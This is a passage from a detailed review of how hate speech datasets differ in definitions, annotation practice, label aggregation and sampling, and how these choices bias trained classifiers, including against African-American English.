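- Possible consequences. Most definitions cover incitement to hatred or violence. Some add discrimination or insults to a group. Nobody has to prove that the consequence occurred.

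Khurana and colleagues applied the list to 20 English datasets. None took the speaker into account, and 15 did not settle whether dominant groups can be targets.

The next table applies three dataset definitions to four invented sentences. The verdicts are interpretations of the written definitions, so actual annotators might decide differently.

| Sentence | Waseem | HatEval | Davidson | Does the verdict flip? |
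|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Women can't drive." | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful if meant as an insult | Only if a Davidson annotator sees a harmless joke |
| "Men can't drive." | Not hateful | Not hateful | Hateful if meant as an insult | **Yes**, if a Davidson annotator sees an insult |
| "Immigrants get flats that should go to locals." | Hateful unless well argued | Hateful | Not hateful | **Yes** |
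| "I'm voting for the ban. #BanIslam" | Hateful | Not hateful | Depends on whether attacking a religion means attacking its members | **Yes** |

The first two sentences differ only in the group they mention. Replacing "women" with "men" reverses the label under Waseem and HatEval, which protect women but not men, and changes nothing under Davidson, which names no groups. The definitions also conflict on the third sentence. HatEval's explicitly lists claims about competition for public resources, but Davidson's requires open hatred or insult, which the sentence doesn't express.

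How the last sentence is classified depends on both target and reference. Waseem's list includes the hashtag #BanIslam, while HatEval covers Muslims only if they are attacked as immigrants or women. Khurana and colleagues note that Dutch law protects believers but leaves ample room for criticism of a religion, yet they consider the hashtag clearly harmful to Muslims.

### Models that fail their own dataset's definition

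If a model trained on Waseem misses an insult to disabled people, that isn't necessarily a fault, since the dataset covers only racism and sexism. A fair test must score each model by the definition used in its training data. Khurana and colleagues built DefVerify to do this. It tests a trained model on each criterion above except the speaker, whom datasets rarely describe, and then searches the training data for causes of failure.

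The test sentences come mostly from HateCheck, a suite of short, deliberately simple English sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. Many are made from templates with a slot for the name of a group. The sentences are sorted by what they test, such as slurs, threats, or swearing without hate. A model's accuracy on each type shows what it can and can't recognise, which one overall score would hide. But HateCheck has its own definition of hate speech, so its labels conflict with the definitions some datasets use.

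Khurana and colleagues tagged each sentence with its target group, type of reference and possible consequence so that they could change the correct answers to suit each dataset. They added sentences about men and white people because HateCheck covered no dominant groups. They also assembled 285 sentences that are offensive but not hateful, for datasets with a separate offensive class. Because the sentences are so simple, the researchers expected a model to get at least about 80% right on anything its dataset's definition clearly covers.

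They trained two types of language model on each of six datasets: Waseem, Davidson, Founta, HateXplain, the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, and the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, which has about 39,600 comments. The models did reasonably well on test data from their own datasets, with macro F1 of roughly 0.68 to 0.83, but most fell short on the simple sentences:

- HateXplain models missed most of the hateful sentences, whether or not the definition mentioned the criterion being tested.
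- Models trained on the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus recognised incitement to violence but missed much of the hate against groups that the definition names, including men.
- Davidson models also did well on violence, but only moderately on incitement to hatred and insults to groups, both of which the definition covers.
- Founta models recognised hate based on gender, sexual orientation and religion, but raised many false alarms.
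- Waseem models did badly on race, gender and nationality. They labelled most of the racist sentences as sexist.

Waseem models correctly passed sentences about men, white people and disabled people. This is only weak evidence that they had learned the limits of the definition, because a model that often misses hate will also pass most sentences outside it. The Dynamically Generated dataset produced the best models, whose main failure was flagging sentences about white people.

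Some of the shortfall came from the label scheme. Davidson, Founta and HateXplain each have an offensive or abusive class, and a model fails the test if it puts a hateful sentence in that class. When Khurana and colleagues removed the class from training, accuracy rose for most criteria in all three datasets. But removing it also raises the share of hate speech in the training data, from about 6% to about 26% in Davidson, so the improvement doesn't prove that the class had caused the errors.

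Keyword searches suggested further causes. In the Waseem training data, only 64 tweets contain the word "black", and only 11 of those are labelled racist. Fewer than 1% of the tweets in the dataset mention trans people. Some labels look like mistakes. For example, "A woman must be obedient" is labelled racist. Many sexist tweets contain phrases like "I'm not sexist", so a model could learn to detect those phrases instead of sexism. In the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, 408 of the 528 training comments that mention men are labelled not hateful, and annotators gave opposite labels to comments calling men trash.

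The short template sentences in these tests look little like tweets, so a model can fail because the texts are unfamiliar, even if it learned the right rule from its training data. Khurana and colleagues removed one source of error by adjusting the labels to fit each definition, but the difference between the training and test texts, known as covariate shift, remains.

Khurana and colleagues also checked whether models transfer better between datasets with similar written definitions, and found no such tendency. Models trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset caught about 90% of Davidson's hate speech and 95% of HateXplain's, more than models trained on datasets with closer definitions. But this test measured only recall on hateful texts, which favors models that flag text readily, and over half of the Dynamically Generated examples are hateful. When they gave that dataset a less even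 class balance, the results on other datasets dropped significantly. The finding therefore doesn't show that definitions are unimportant, especially since the models often hadn't learned the written definitions.

### Changing the definition and keeping the texts

Relabelling old texts under a new definition gives more direct evidence. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) asked ten law students whether posts from existing datasets broke any of eleven rules. The rules came from Canada's Criminal Code, provincial and territorial human rights codes, and the policies of five social media platforms. At least three students judged each post, and the majority judgement decided its label.

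| Source of the posts | Posts | Harmful under the original labels | Violations under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Speech | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| SBIC | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| CounterContext | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| HateXplain | 20 | 8 | 10 |

The number of posts labeled harmful fell from 33 of 70 to 12 of 70. Luo and colleagues publish only totals, not changes to individual posts, but the totals imply that at least 25 of the 70 labels (36%) changed. The true share could be higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers also took 418 comments from Civil Comments with toxicity scores above 0.5, and only 10 broke any of the rules.

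One post that lost its hate speech label under the legal definition asks how anyone could lend money to a person who can be deported at will. Luo and colleagues consider this discrimination but not hate speech, which in law requires something closer to dehumanising or humiliating a person over a protected characteristic. A legal definition doesn't always produce fewer positives, since it produced more in HateXplain.

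Law students replaced the original annotators, so the definition wasn't the only thing that changed. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-controlled comparison. The same three people, all trained in law or criminology, took 100 tweets that HatEval labels hateful and judged whether each was prosecutable under each of three countries' laws.

| Law | All three experts: yes | Two: yes | One: yes | None: yes |
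|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Italy | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| UK | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 |

By majority vote, 20 of the tweets were prosecutable in Greece, 25 in Italy and 19 in the UK. Replacing HatEval's definition with one of these laws would therefore remove between 75% and 81% of the positive labels. The totals are close, but the laws cover partly different tweets. The Italian law does not deal with gender, so most attacks on women fell outside it, while the UK law covered many attacks on immigrants that the Greek and Italian laws did not. The experts also disagreed a good deal, especially over Greek law, so the small differences between the totals mean little.

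The same classifier can also score differently when the definition changes. In *Harmful Language Datasets*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers relabel posts from Davidson, TRAC and Jigsaw/Kaggle under five definitions (toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, and a catch-all covering any of the four), with the instructions and examples otherwise unchanged. They trained a classifier on Davidson's original offensive labels and tested it on the TRAC posts. Its predictions matched 63% of TRAC's original labels, 56% of the new "offensive" labels and 83% of the new "toxic" labels.

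The classifier had learned what Davidson's annotators called offensive. On these posts, that was closer to the new definition of "toxic" than to the new definition of "offensive", which came from a different dataset. The test sets were small, and the study doesn't report what share of labels changed, but a 27-point gap is large enough to matter to anyone choosing a dataset by its label's name.

### Whether one definition could serve everyone

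A common definition would have advantages. Pachinger and colleagues point out that inconsistent labels make it hard to train models on several datasets together, and they want more unified resources. In their 2020 guidelines, Fortuna and colleagues advise researchers not to invent new categories for concepts that already have a name.

Definitions of harm differ because people use them for different purposes. A court decides whether to punish someone, so its definition has to leave room for free speech. A platform decides whether to remove a post, and it may want a broader definition to keep its users safe. A researcher studying which groups the public sees as targets can't use a definition that lists those groups, because the list would decide the answer in advance. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) traces the differences between legal, academic and platform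 definitions to such goals.

The same legal text can lead to different rules. European Union law requires member states to punish incitement to hatred or violence, but leaves the exact meaning of "inciting" to national courts. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) therefore had to base its annotation guidelines for this law partly on German cases. Under those cases, a statement must be both capable of stirring up hostility towards a group and intended to do so. Annotators following another country's cases could reach different labels from the same EU text.

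Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, also object to a universal definition on political grounds, because whoever defines hate speech decides which groups are protected and which speech is penalized. They recommend narrower definitions that state the place, culture and goals they are meant for.

Advocates of unification could get much of what they want if teams described their definitions in the same terms, as the Hate Speech Criteria allow, even if the definitions themselves still differed. Someone combining two datasets could then see, for example, that one counts attacks on men and the other doesn't, and relabel those texts before combining them. The descriptions would still cover only the written rules, and the DefVerify results show how far a trained model can depart from them.

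## How annotators change a definition while applying it

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 71 had adopted an earlier definition. Even when two teams borrow the same definition and keep its scope, they can end up applying different rules during annotation. Annotators find posts that the definition doesn't settle, misunderstand what they should label, or disagree with the definition and follow their own standards. The team then reduces the votes to one label per post, which hides how the annotators reached their decisions.

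HASOC, a 2019 collection of social media posts in several languages, came with one short set of guidelines. In *The problem of varying annotations to identify abusive language in social media*, Seemann, Lee and colleagues (2023) checked 500 posts from each of nine datasets against the dataset's own guidelines. They disputed 25% of the labels in HASOC's English part but only 2% in its German part. The 25% is a rate of disagreement rather than error, because the reviewers' judgement is one more opinion and some posts were unclear without their context. But two of the English tweets contained the same insulting hashtag and no other abuse, yet had opposite labels, and it is hard to see how one rule could have produced both.

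### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually check annotation by measuring how often annotators agree. The raw percentage can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, because people will then often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of agreement, and P_e is the share expected if annotators handed out labels at random, each label at its usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are two invented pairs of annotators, each labelling 100 posts:

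| | Both say hateful | Only one does | Neither does | P_o | P_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 4 | 12 | 84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Pair B | 44 | 12 | 44 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Suppose two pairs of annotators label 100 posts, and each pair agrees on 88. In pair B, each person labels 50 posts "hateful", so they would agree on about 50 posts by chance. In pair A, each person labels only 10 posts "hateful", so they would agree on about 82 by chance (0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82), and their actual agreement is only slightly better than that.

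Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works for ratings on a scale. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. Agreement on hate speech labels often falls well below these levels. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* cites a kappa of 0.46 between professional content moderators.

Agreement statistics such as kappa measure how consistent annotators are with each other, not whether they followed the definition. Annotators who all misread an instruction in the same way could still have a kappa of 1. HASOC's kappa was 0.36 for English and 0.43 for German, but readers could infer little from those figures about the gap that Seemann and colleagues found.

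### What changes when annotators see a definition

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether people agree more about what is hate speech when they are given a definition. They showed 56 people 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis and asked whether each was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. They randomly chose 25 participants to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

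| | With definition | Without definition | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Should be banned | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

Seeing the definition clearly changed only the answers about banning. People who weren't shown it wanted to ban fewer than half as many tweets as they called hate speech. People who were shown it gave different answers to the hate speech and banning questions in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. A simpler explanation is that the definition came from Twitter's list of forbidden conduct, so anyone who thought a tweet fitted it had little reason to oppose a ban.

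The definition did not consistently improve agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions. Even the researchers, who knew the literature, reached only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set of tweets. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect on what people called hate speech, but its results don't suggest that a short definition is enough to make annotators interchangeable.

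### Recording opinions or enforcing a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a team should decide in advance whether it wants annotators' opinions. In *descriptive annotation*, the team records what each annotator believes. In *prescriptive annotation*, it asks annotators to apply one rule, set out in the guidelines, even if they disagree with it.

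In one experiment, 60 UK crowd workers, split into three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The prescriptive group answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and had detailed guidelines to consult. The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but with a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it.

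| Group | Average agreement | κ | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 | 67% |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 71% |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 68% |

Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their personal opinions. The two groups also showed no systematic difference in which tweets they disagreed on, so people with little guidance probably fell back on their own views. The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, even though every tweet was one that had split Davidson's annotators. This shows that people can apply a detailed rule consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule is good.

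A descriptive dataset is useful for studying how opinions of harm vary, or for predicting how many users would object to a post. It needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post to represent a population, and low agreement among them may reflect real differences of opinion. A prescriptive dataset suits a company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy. Disagreement in a prescriptive dataset means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. Röttger and colleagues could not clearly place the Waseem or Davidson datasets in either category. The labels in such datasets mix a partial rule with personal opinion, and someone using the data can't tell which one a given label reflects.

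The form of the task also affects how annotators label, even apart from the definition. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a labelling task. The share of posts labelled as hate speech or offensive language differed considerably between versions, and so did the predictions of BERT models trained on those labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), seven language models labelled 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs with the same definitions. Their labels were reliable but also varied with the task design.

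### Majority votes and contested posts

Under majority vote, a post gets the same "hateful" label whether all five annotators call it hateful or only three do. Replacing one of those three with someone who disagreed would flip the 3-to-2 label, while flipping the unanimous label would take three such replacements.

Annotators often disagree. Founta and colleagues collected five votes per tweet, and at least four annotators chose the same label on about 56% of the tweets. On about 37%, the winning label had three votes. On the remaining 7.5% it had only two, which is enough to win when the other three go to different labels.

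The effect of a different annotator pool can be calculated. If a share q of the pool would call a post hateful, the chance that at least three of five randomly chosen members do so is

P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

| Post | Pool A: would call it hateful | Pool A: majority label "hateful" | Pool B: would call it hateful | Pool B: majority label "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 99.9% of the time | 75% | 90% of the time |
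| Contested | 60% | 68% of the time | 40% | 32% of the time |

Members of pool B are 20 percentage points less likely than members of pool A to call either post hateful. Switching from pool A to pool B almost never changes the clear post's label, but it reverses the contested post's usual label. Even within pool A, two separate groups of five would disagree on the contested post's label 43% of the time.

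The experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows this with real tweets. Davidson's annotators had labelled 100 of the 200 tweets hateful and 100 not hateful, always by two votes to one. The agreement figures for the descriptive group imply that it chose one of the two labels only about a fifth of the time. At most 82 tweets could have received that label from half the group or more, so the group's majority vote would have changed at least 18 of the 200 original labels.

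Some tweets appear more than once in the Founta dataset, which makes it an accidental test of the same thing. Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020) report in *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* that over 10% of the tweets are retweets, most of them with inconsistent labels. For example, one copy of a tweet calling for trans boys to play trans boys is labelled hate, and another is labelled normal. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) gives a much lower count of 2,017 duplicated tweets, perhaps because it counts duplicates differently.

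Awal and colleagues suspect that two copies of the same text received different labels because different people judged them. The text, written definition and pool of workers were the same, so this variation comes from the annotation itself. It also limits the score of any classifier that sees only the text, because the classifier has to give both copies the same label and will be marked wrong on one of them.

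### Who the annotators are

Annotator pools can differ in ways that have little to do with the definition. Of the crowd workers who labelled Founta's English tweets, 48% were from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States, and two thirds were men. Founta and colleagues don't test whether this affected the labels, but other studies have found that annotators' backgrounds can affect how they label. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and another study in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* links labels to age and personality among 170 annotators, though its survey used only one hateful and one neutral post.

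Majority voting gives the largest group of annotators the most influence. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) studied SBIC, a dataset of about 45,000 posts whose annotators were 80% white. They found that 17.4% of the Black annotators had voted against the final label at least once, compared with 12% of the white annotators. This comparison is rough, since people who label more posts have more chances to be outvoted.

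A single person can also have a large influence. One annotator voted on 5,730 HateXplain posts, about 28% of the dataset. Each post had only three votes, so that person's reading of the guidelines could decide the label whenever the other two annotators disagreed.

### Inferring each annotator's rule

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied the same problem in labels for chatbot safety. They distinguish three causes of disagreement:

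- Operational failure: an annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out badly.
- Policy ambiguity: the wording of the safety policy allows more than one reading.
- Value pluralism: annotators hold different views about what is harmful.

Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The researchers therefore inferred each annotator's rule from the labels alone. They had GPT-4o pick out safety-related words and phrases from BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and condensed these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software then marked which concepts appeared in each text, about ten on average.

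Finally, they fitted a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version is a list of concept combinations, and a text counts as unsafe if it matches any of them and safe otherwise. Two annotators can then be compared by listing the combinations that only one of them uses.

To check the fitted models, the researchers told one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the models recovered the difference. For five AI annotators without such instructions, the models matched between 71% and 83% of the labels on BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons. For one of these annotators, the small model Qwen3-4B, the list of combinations was 73% accurate but identified only 47% of the texts the annotator had labeled unsafe, so the inferred rules are best read as partial descriptions of how annotators label.

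In the DICES dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers compared each person's inferred rule with one fitted to safety experts' labels. Some people marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot answered safely. This was an operational failure, because they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's answer. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called such answers safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so the researchers classed these cases as policy ambiguity.

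To study value pluralism, researchers fitted models to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly, then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe. Most groups had rules covering some conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not.

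Changing the subject appears in these results both as an ambiguity in the policy and as a difference in values between age groups. The fitted models can't distinguish between the two, because they show which texts people treat differently but not why. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge this and say the line between ambiguity and pluralism is often blurred.

### What a better guideline can fix

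Policy ambiguity is the easiest of the three causes to fix by rewriting the guidelines. The DICES policy could specify whether changing the subject counts as a safe answer, so annotators would no longer have to guess. But two teams could still write different rules for the same case.

Better guidelines fix only some operational failures. A prominent instruction to judge only the chatbot's answer would help annotators who had misunderstood the task but would do little about carelessness. Reducing carelessness takes training and quality checks, such as questions with known answers.

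No guideline can make all annotators hold the same values. Instructions can lead annotators to put their own views aside, as the prescriptive group in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues largely did, but the annotators may still disagree about what is harmful, and their views may still affect some of their labels. In a study that Röttger and colleagues cite, targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it.

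To preserve such differences, a team has to represent them in the data or the model. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's model, so that it also flags what those groups consider unsafe. But the rules can only add unsafe labels, not remove them, so this helps only groups that find the majority too lenient. It would not help speakers of African American English whose ordinary speech other annotators had marked as toxic.

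## How sampling ties harm to topics, words and authors

A random sample of texts contains very little harm. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from everything posted on Twitter on 21 September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. Three people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. Among the 20,000 tweets for Kenya, annotators found only 31 hateful ones, far too few to train a classifier.

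Most teams use focused sampling. Searching for slurs finds open abuse but misses abuse in polite language. Searching by topic can find subtler abuse, but only on subjects the team thought of. Some teams also collect the posts of known abusers, which ties the harmful class to the habits of a few people.

### How a search term becomes a sign of harm

Write s = 1 when a text gets into the dataset. If the team searches by words, the search doesn't change what label a given text deserves, so p(y = 1 | x, s = 1) = p(y = 1 | x). But a classifier has to generalise from parts of texts, such as a single word w. The share of harmful texts among those containing w can be very different inside the dataset, because the search decides which of them the classifier sees:

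p(y = 1 | w, s = 1) ≠ p(y = 1 | w)

A classifier can learn a link between a word and harm that exists only in its training data, even if every label is correct.

The effect of searching for slurs depends partly on how many harmless uses the search brings in. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, counted slurs and swear words in several datasets. In the Davidson dataset, which was collected by searching with a slur lexicon, 99% of the tweets contain at least one such word, and only 22 of the 1,430 hateful tweets contain none. In the Founta dataset, which is mostly a random sample, 32% of the tweets contain one. BERT models trained on either dataset tended to miss abuse that contained no slurs or swear words.

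The Founta model was also much more likely than the Davidson model to flag harmless tweets that contained a slur or swear word. Nearly all of Davidson's harmless tweets contain one, compared with 8% of Founta's, so the Davidson model's training data contained far more evidence that these words can be harmless. Davidson's annotators were also warned not to judge tweets by words alone.

### Topics and authors in the Waseem dataset

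In *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019), Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer compared six datasets. Three combine a random sample with added texts that were likely to be abusive, and the other three were collected using topics or search terms that attract abuse. Wiegand and colleagues reduced all the labels to abusive or not abusive and trained a fastText classifier on each dataset. They also used a lexicon to estimate how much of the abuse was explicit, meaning it contained an abusive word. Implicit abuse uses other means, such as stereotypes or sarcasm. The last column shows the average of their cross-dataset scores.

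| Dataset | Sampling | Explicit share of abuse | Macro F1 on its own data | Average macro F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw/Kaggle | Boosted random | 77% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Founta | Boosted random | 76% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Razavi (1,525 texts from mixed sources) | Boosted random | 65% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Warner (3,438 texts from mixed sources) | By topic | 51% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Waseem | By topic | 44% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
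| TRAC | By topic | 33% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Implicit abuse should be harder to detect, and classifiers tested on the same dataset they were trained on do mostly score lower when less of the abuse is explicit. The exception is the Waseem dataset, where more than half of the abuse is implicit but the classifier scored almost as well as the one trained on Razavi.

To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information with the abusive class:

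PMI(w) = log [p(abusive | w) / p(abusive)]

A word scores high if tweets containing it are abusive much more often than tweets in general. In Founta, the top ten were nearly all swear words and slurs. In Waseem, they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because Waseem and Hovy's search had collected many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. The other topic-based datasets had similar problems. In Warner, which contains many antisemitic posts, "Hollywood" was a strong sign of abuse, and in TRAC, common Arabic names were.

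Wiegand and colleagues then gave the Waseem classifier 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were, so more than nine in ten flags were wrong. When they removed 25 innocuous topic words from the Waseem data and retrained the classifier, its score on that data fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Removing the 17 search terms instead of the topic words lowered it to 0.76. These tests probably understate the problem, since the 25 words came only from the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse.

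A few authors wrote most of the dataset's hateful tweets, and they split between racism and sexism. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. Two research teams had added information about authors to their classifiers and tested them only on this dataset. Real abuse comes from many more people, so such information should help much less elsewhere.

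Wiegand and colleagues conclude that biased sampling produced the high score of Waseem's classifier on its own dataset, and that such bias affects datasets with more implicit abuse more strongly. Their evidence about Waseem is strong. The general pattern is less clear, because TRAC has the least explicit abuse of all six datasets, yet its classifier still worked better on other datasets than Waseem's or Warner's. The datasets also differ in size, source and share of abuse.

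### Two sampling strategies on one corpus

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, removed one of these differences by applying both strategies to the same corpus. They did this separately for the Jigsaw/Kaggle comments from Wikipedia and for 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments. From each corpus they drew random samples of 20,000 comments, and others restricted to comments containing words such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism". For Civil Comments, they also drew samples using only the word "Trump". They trained and tested a support vector machine within each sample. The macro F1 scores below are calculated from their results for each class.

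| Corpus | Sample | Share abusive | F1 on abusive class | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Wikipedia | Many topics | 6.2% | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Civil Comments | Many topics | 9.3% | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Civil Comments | "Trump" | 13.6% | 0.39 | 0.66 |

Razo and Kübler report a difference of about 1% between the two sampling strategies, which matches the difference in accuracy on Civil Comments. Accuracy reflects little of the effect because over 90% of the comments are harmless. On the abusive class, sampling by topic lowered F1 by 14 points for Wikipedia and 5 for Civil Comments. Some of the Wikipedia drop may come from the smaller share of abuse.

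Still, changing the corpus affected the score more than changing the sampling strategy did. With random sampling, F1 on the abusive class was 32 points lower for Civil Comments than for Wikipedia. This supports their conclusion that the source of the text can matter more than how it is sampled, although the two corpora differ in their labels and thresholds for abuse as well as in the kind of text.

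The replication weakens Wiegand and colleagues' comparison of the six datasets, since differences in home scores may have little to do with sampling. It also casts doubt on their measure of explicit abuse. Razo and Kübler ran the same lexicon on the Wikipedia comments and found at least one of its "abusive" words in 77% of the harmless comments. The lexicon may still rank the datasets correctly, but its percentages are a poor estimate of how much abuse is explicit.

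Razo and Kübler's findings don't affect the football result, because they did not test any classifier outside its own sample or look for innocuous words that predicted abuse. Their samples were also probably less skewed than the Waseem dataset, because they drew them from large existing corpora rather than collecting particular authors' posts. The "Trump" sample gives Wiegand and colleagues some support, since abuse was easier to detect in it than in the sample with many topics. A narrow topic can raise a classifier's score on its own sample, although the larger share of abuse in the "Trump" sample may also have helped.

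### Harmless texts have topics too

A skewed selection of harmless texts can also mislead a classifier. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) sorted about 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity into 20 topics. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Eleven topics, covering 54% of the comments, were mostly about work on Wikipedia, such as editing, citing sources and deleting articles. Few of these comments were toxic.

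The researchers trained BERT on all the comments and tested it on tweets from the Founta and Waseem datasets. They then trained it again without the harmless comments on Wikipedia topics, and finally without any comments on those topics. The table shows the share of each class that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Test tweets | All comments | Without harmless Wikipedia topics | Without any Wikipedia topics |
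|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Founta, hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Waseem, racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Waseem, sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Founta, normal | 96% | 97% | 97% |

The paper's discussion gives 96% for the first result, but its results table gives 94%, rising to 96% only after the harmless Wikipedia topics are removed. Either way, the classifier recognised Founta's broad "abusive" class far better than the narrower classes. The overall macro F1 of about 0.90 did not show this difference, because abusive tweets outnumber the other three harmful classes combined by more than two to one.

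Removing the harmless Wikipedia topics improved the results for every class. Class balance can't explain this, because when Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko changed only the ratio of toxic to harmless comments, the classifier caught more abuse but also raised more false alarms. In another test, they trained it only on the Wikipedia topics. Nearly all the harmless text in that training data was about running an encyclopedia, so the classifier flagged many ordinary tweets.

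Macro F1 on Wikipedia stayed at 0.89 after the removal, and a team could find such topics before paying anyone to label the comments. But the gains were small, and the retrained classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attribute the poor results on narrow classes partly to the general definition of toxicity and partly to the small number of training examples about particular groups.

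### African-American English

A search for slurs can also over-sample people who use the listed words in ordinary conversation. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested this for African-American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then ran the classifiers on tweets from users whose language was statistically associated with either Black or white neighbourhoods in the United States.

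| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem (2016), partly relabelled by activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck (tweets found with ten keywords) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
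| Founta | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so some of the difference could be due to how often the two groups swear. To check, the researchers compared tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed, but many remained. Among tweets containing "bitch", the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

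Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trace part of the bias to the search terms used to collect the Davidson dataset. African-American English is over-represented because some of those terms are common in the dialect, and its speakers used them more often than other people used the remaining terms. The search also left out almost all tweets without a listed term, so the classifier's training data contained little ordinary writing in the dialect. Annotation also contributes to the bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues showed that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect.

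The effect still appears in recent tests. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) used toxic-bert, a public classifier trained on the Jigsaw/Kaggle data, to score 10,000 tweets in each dialect from the same source as the 2019 study. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African-American English and 0.15 for standard American English. However, the classifier is several years old, and these tweets had no toxicity labels either.

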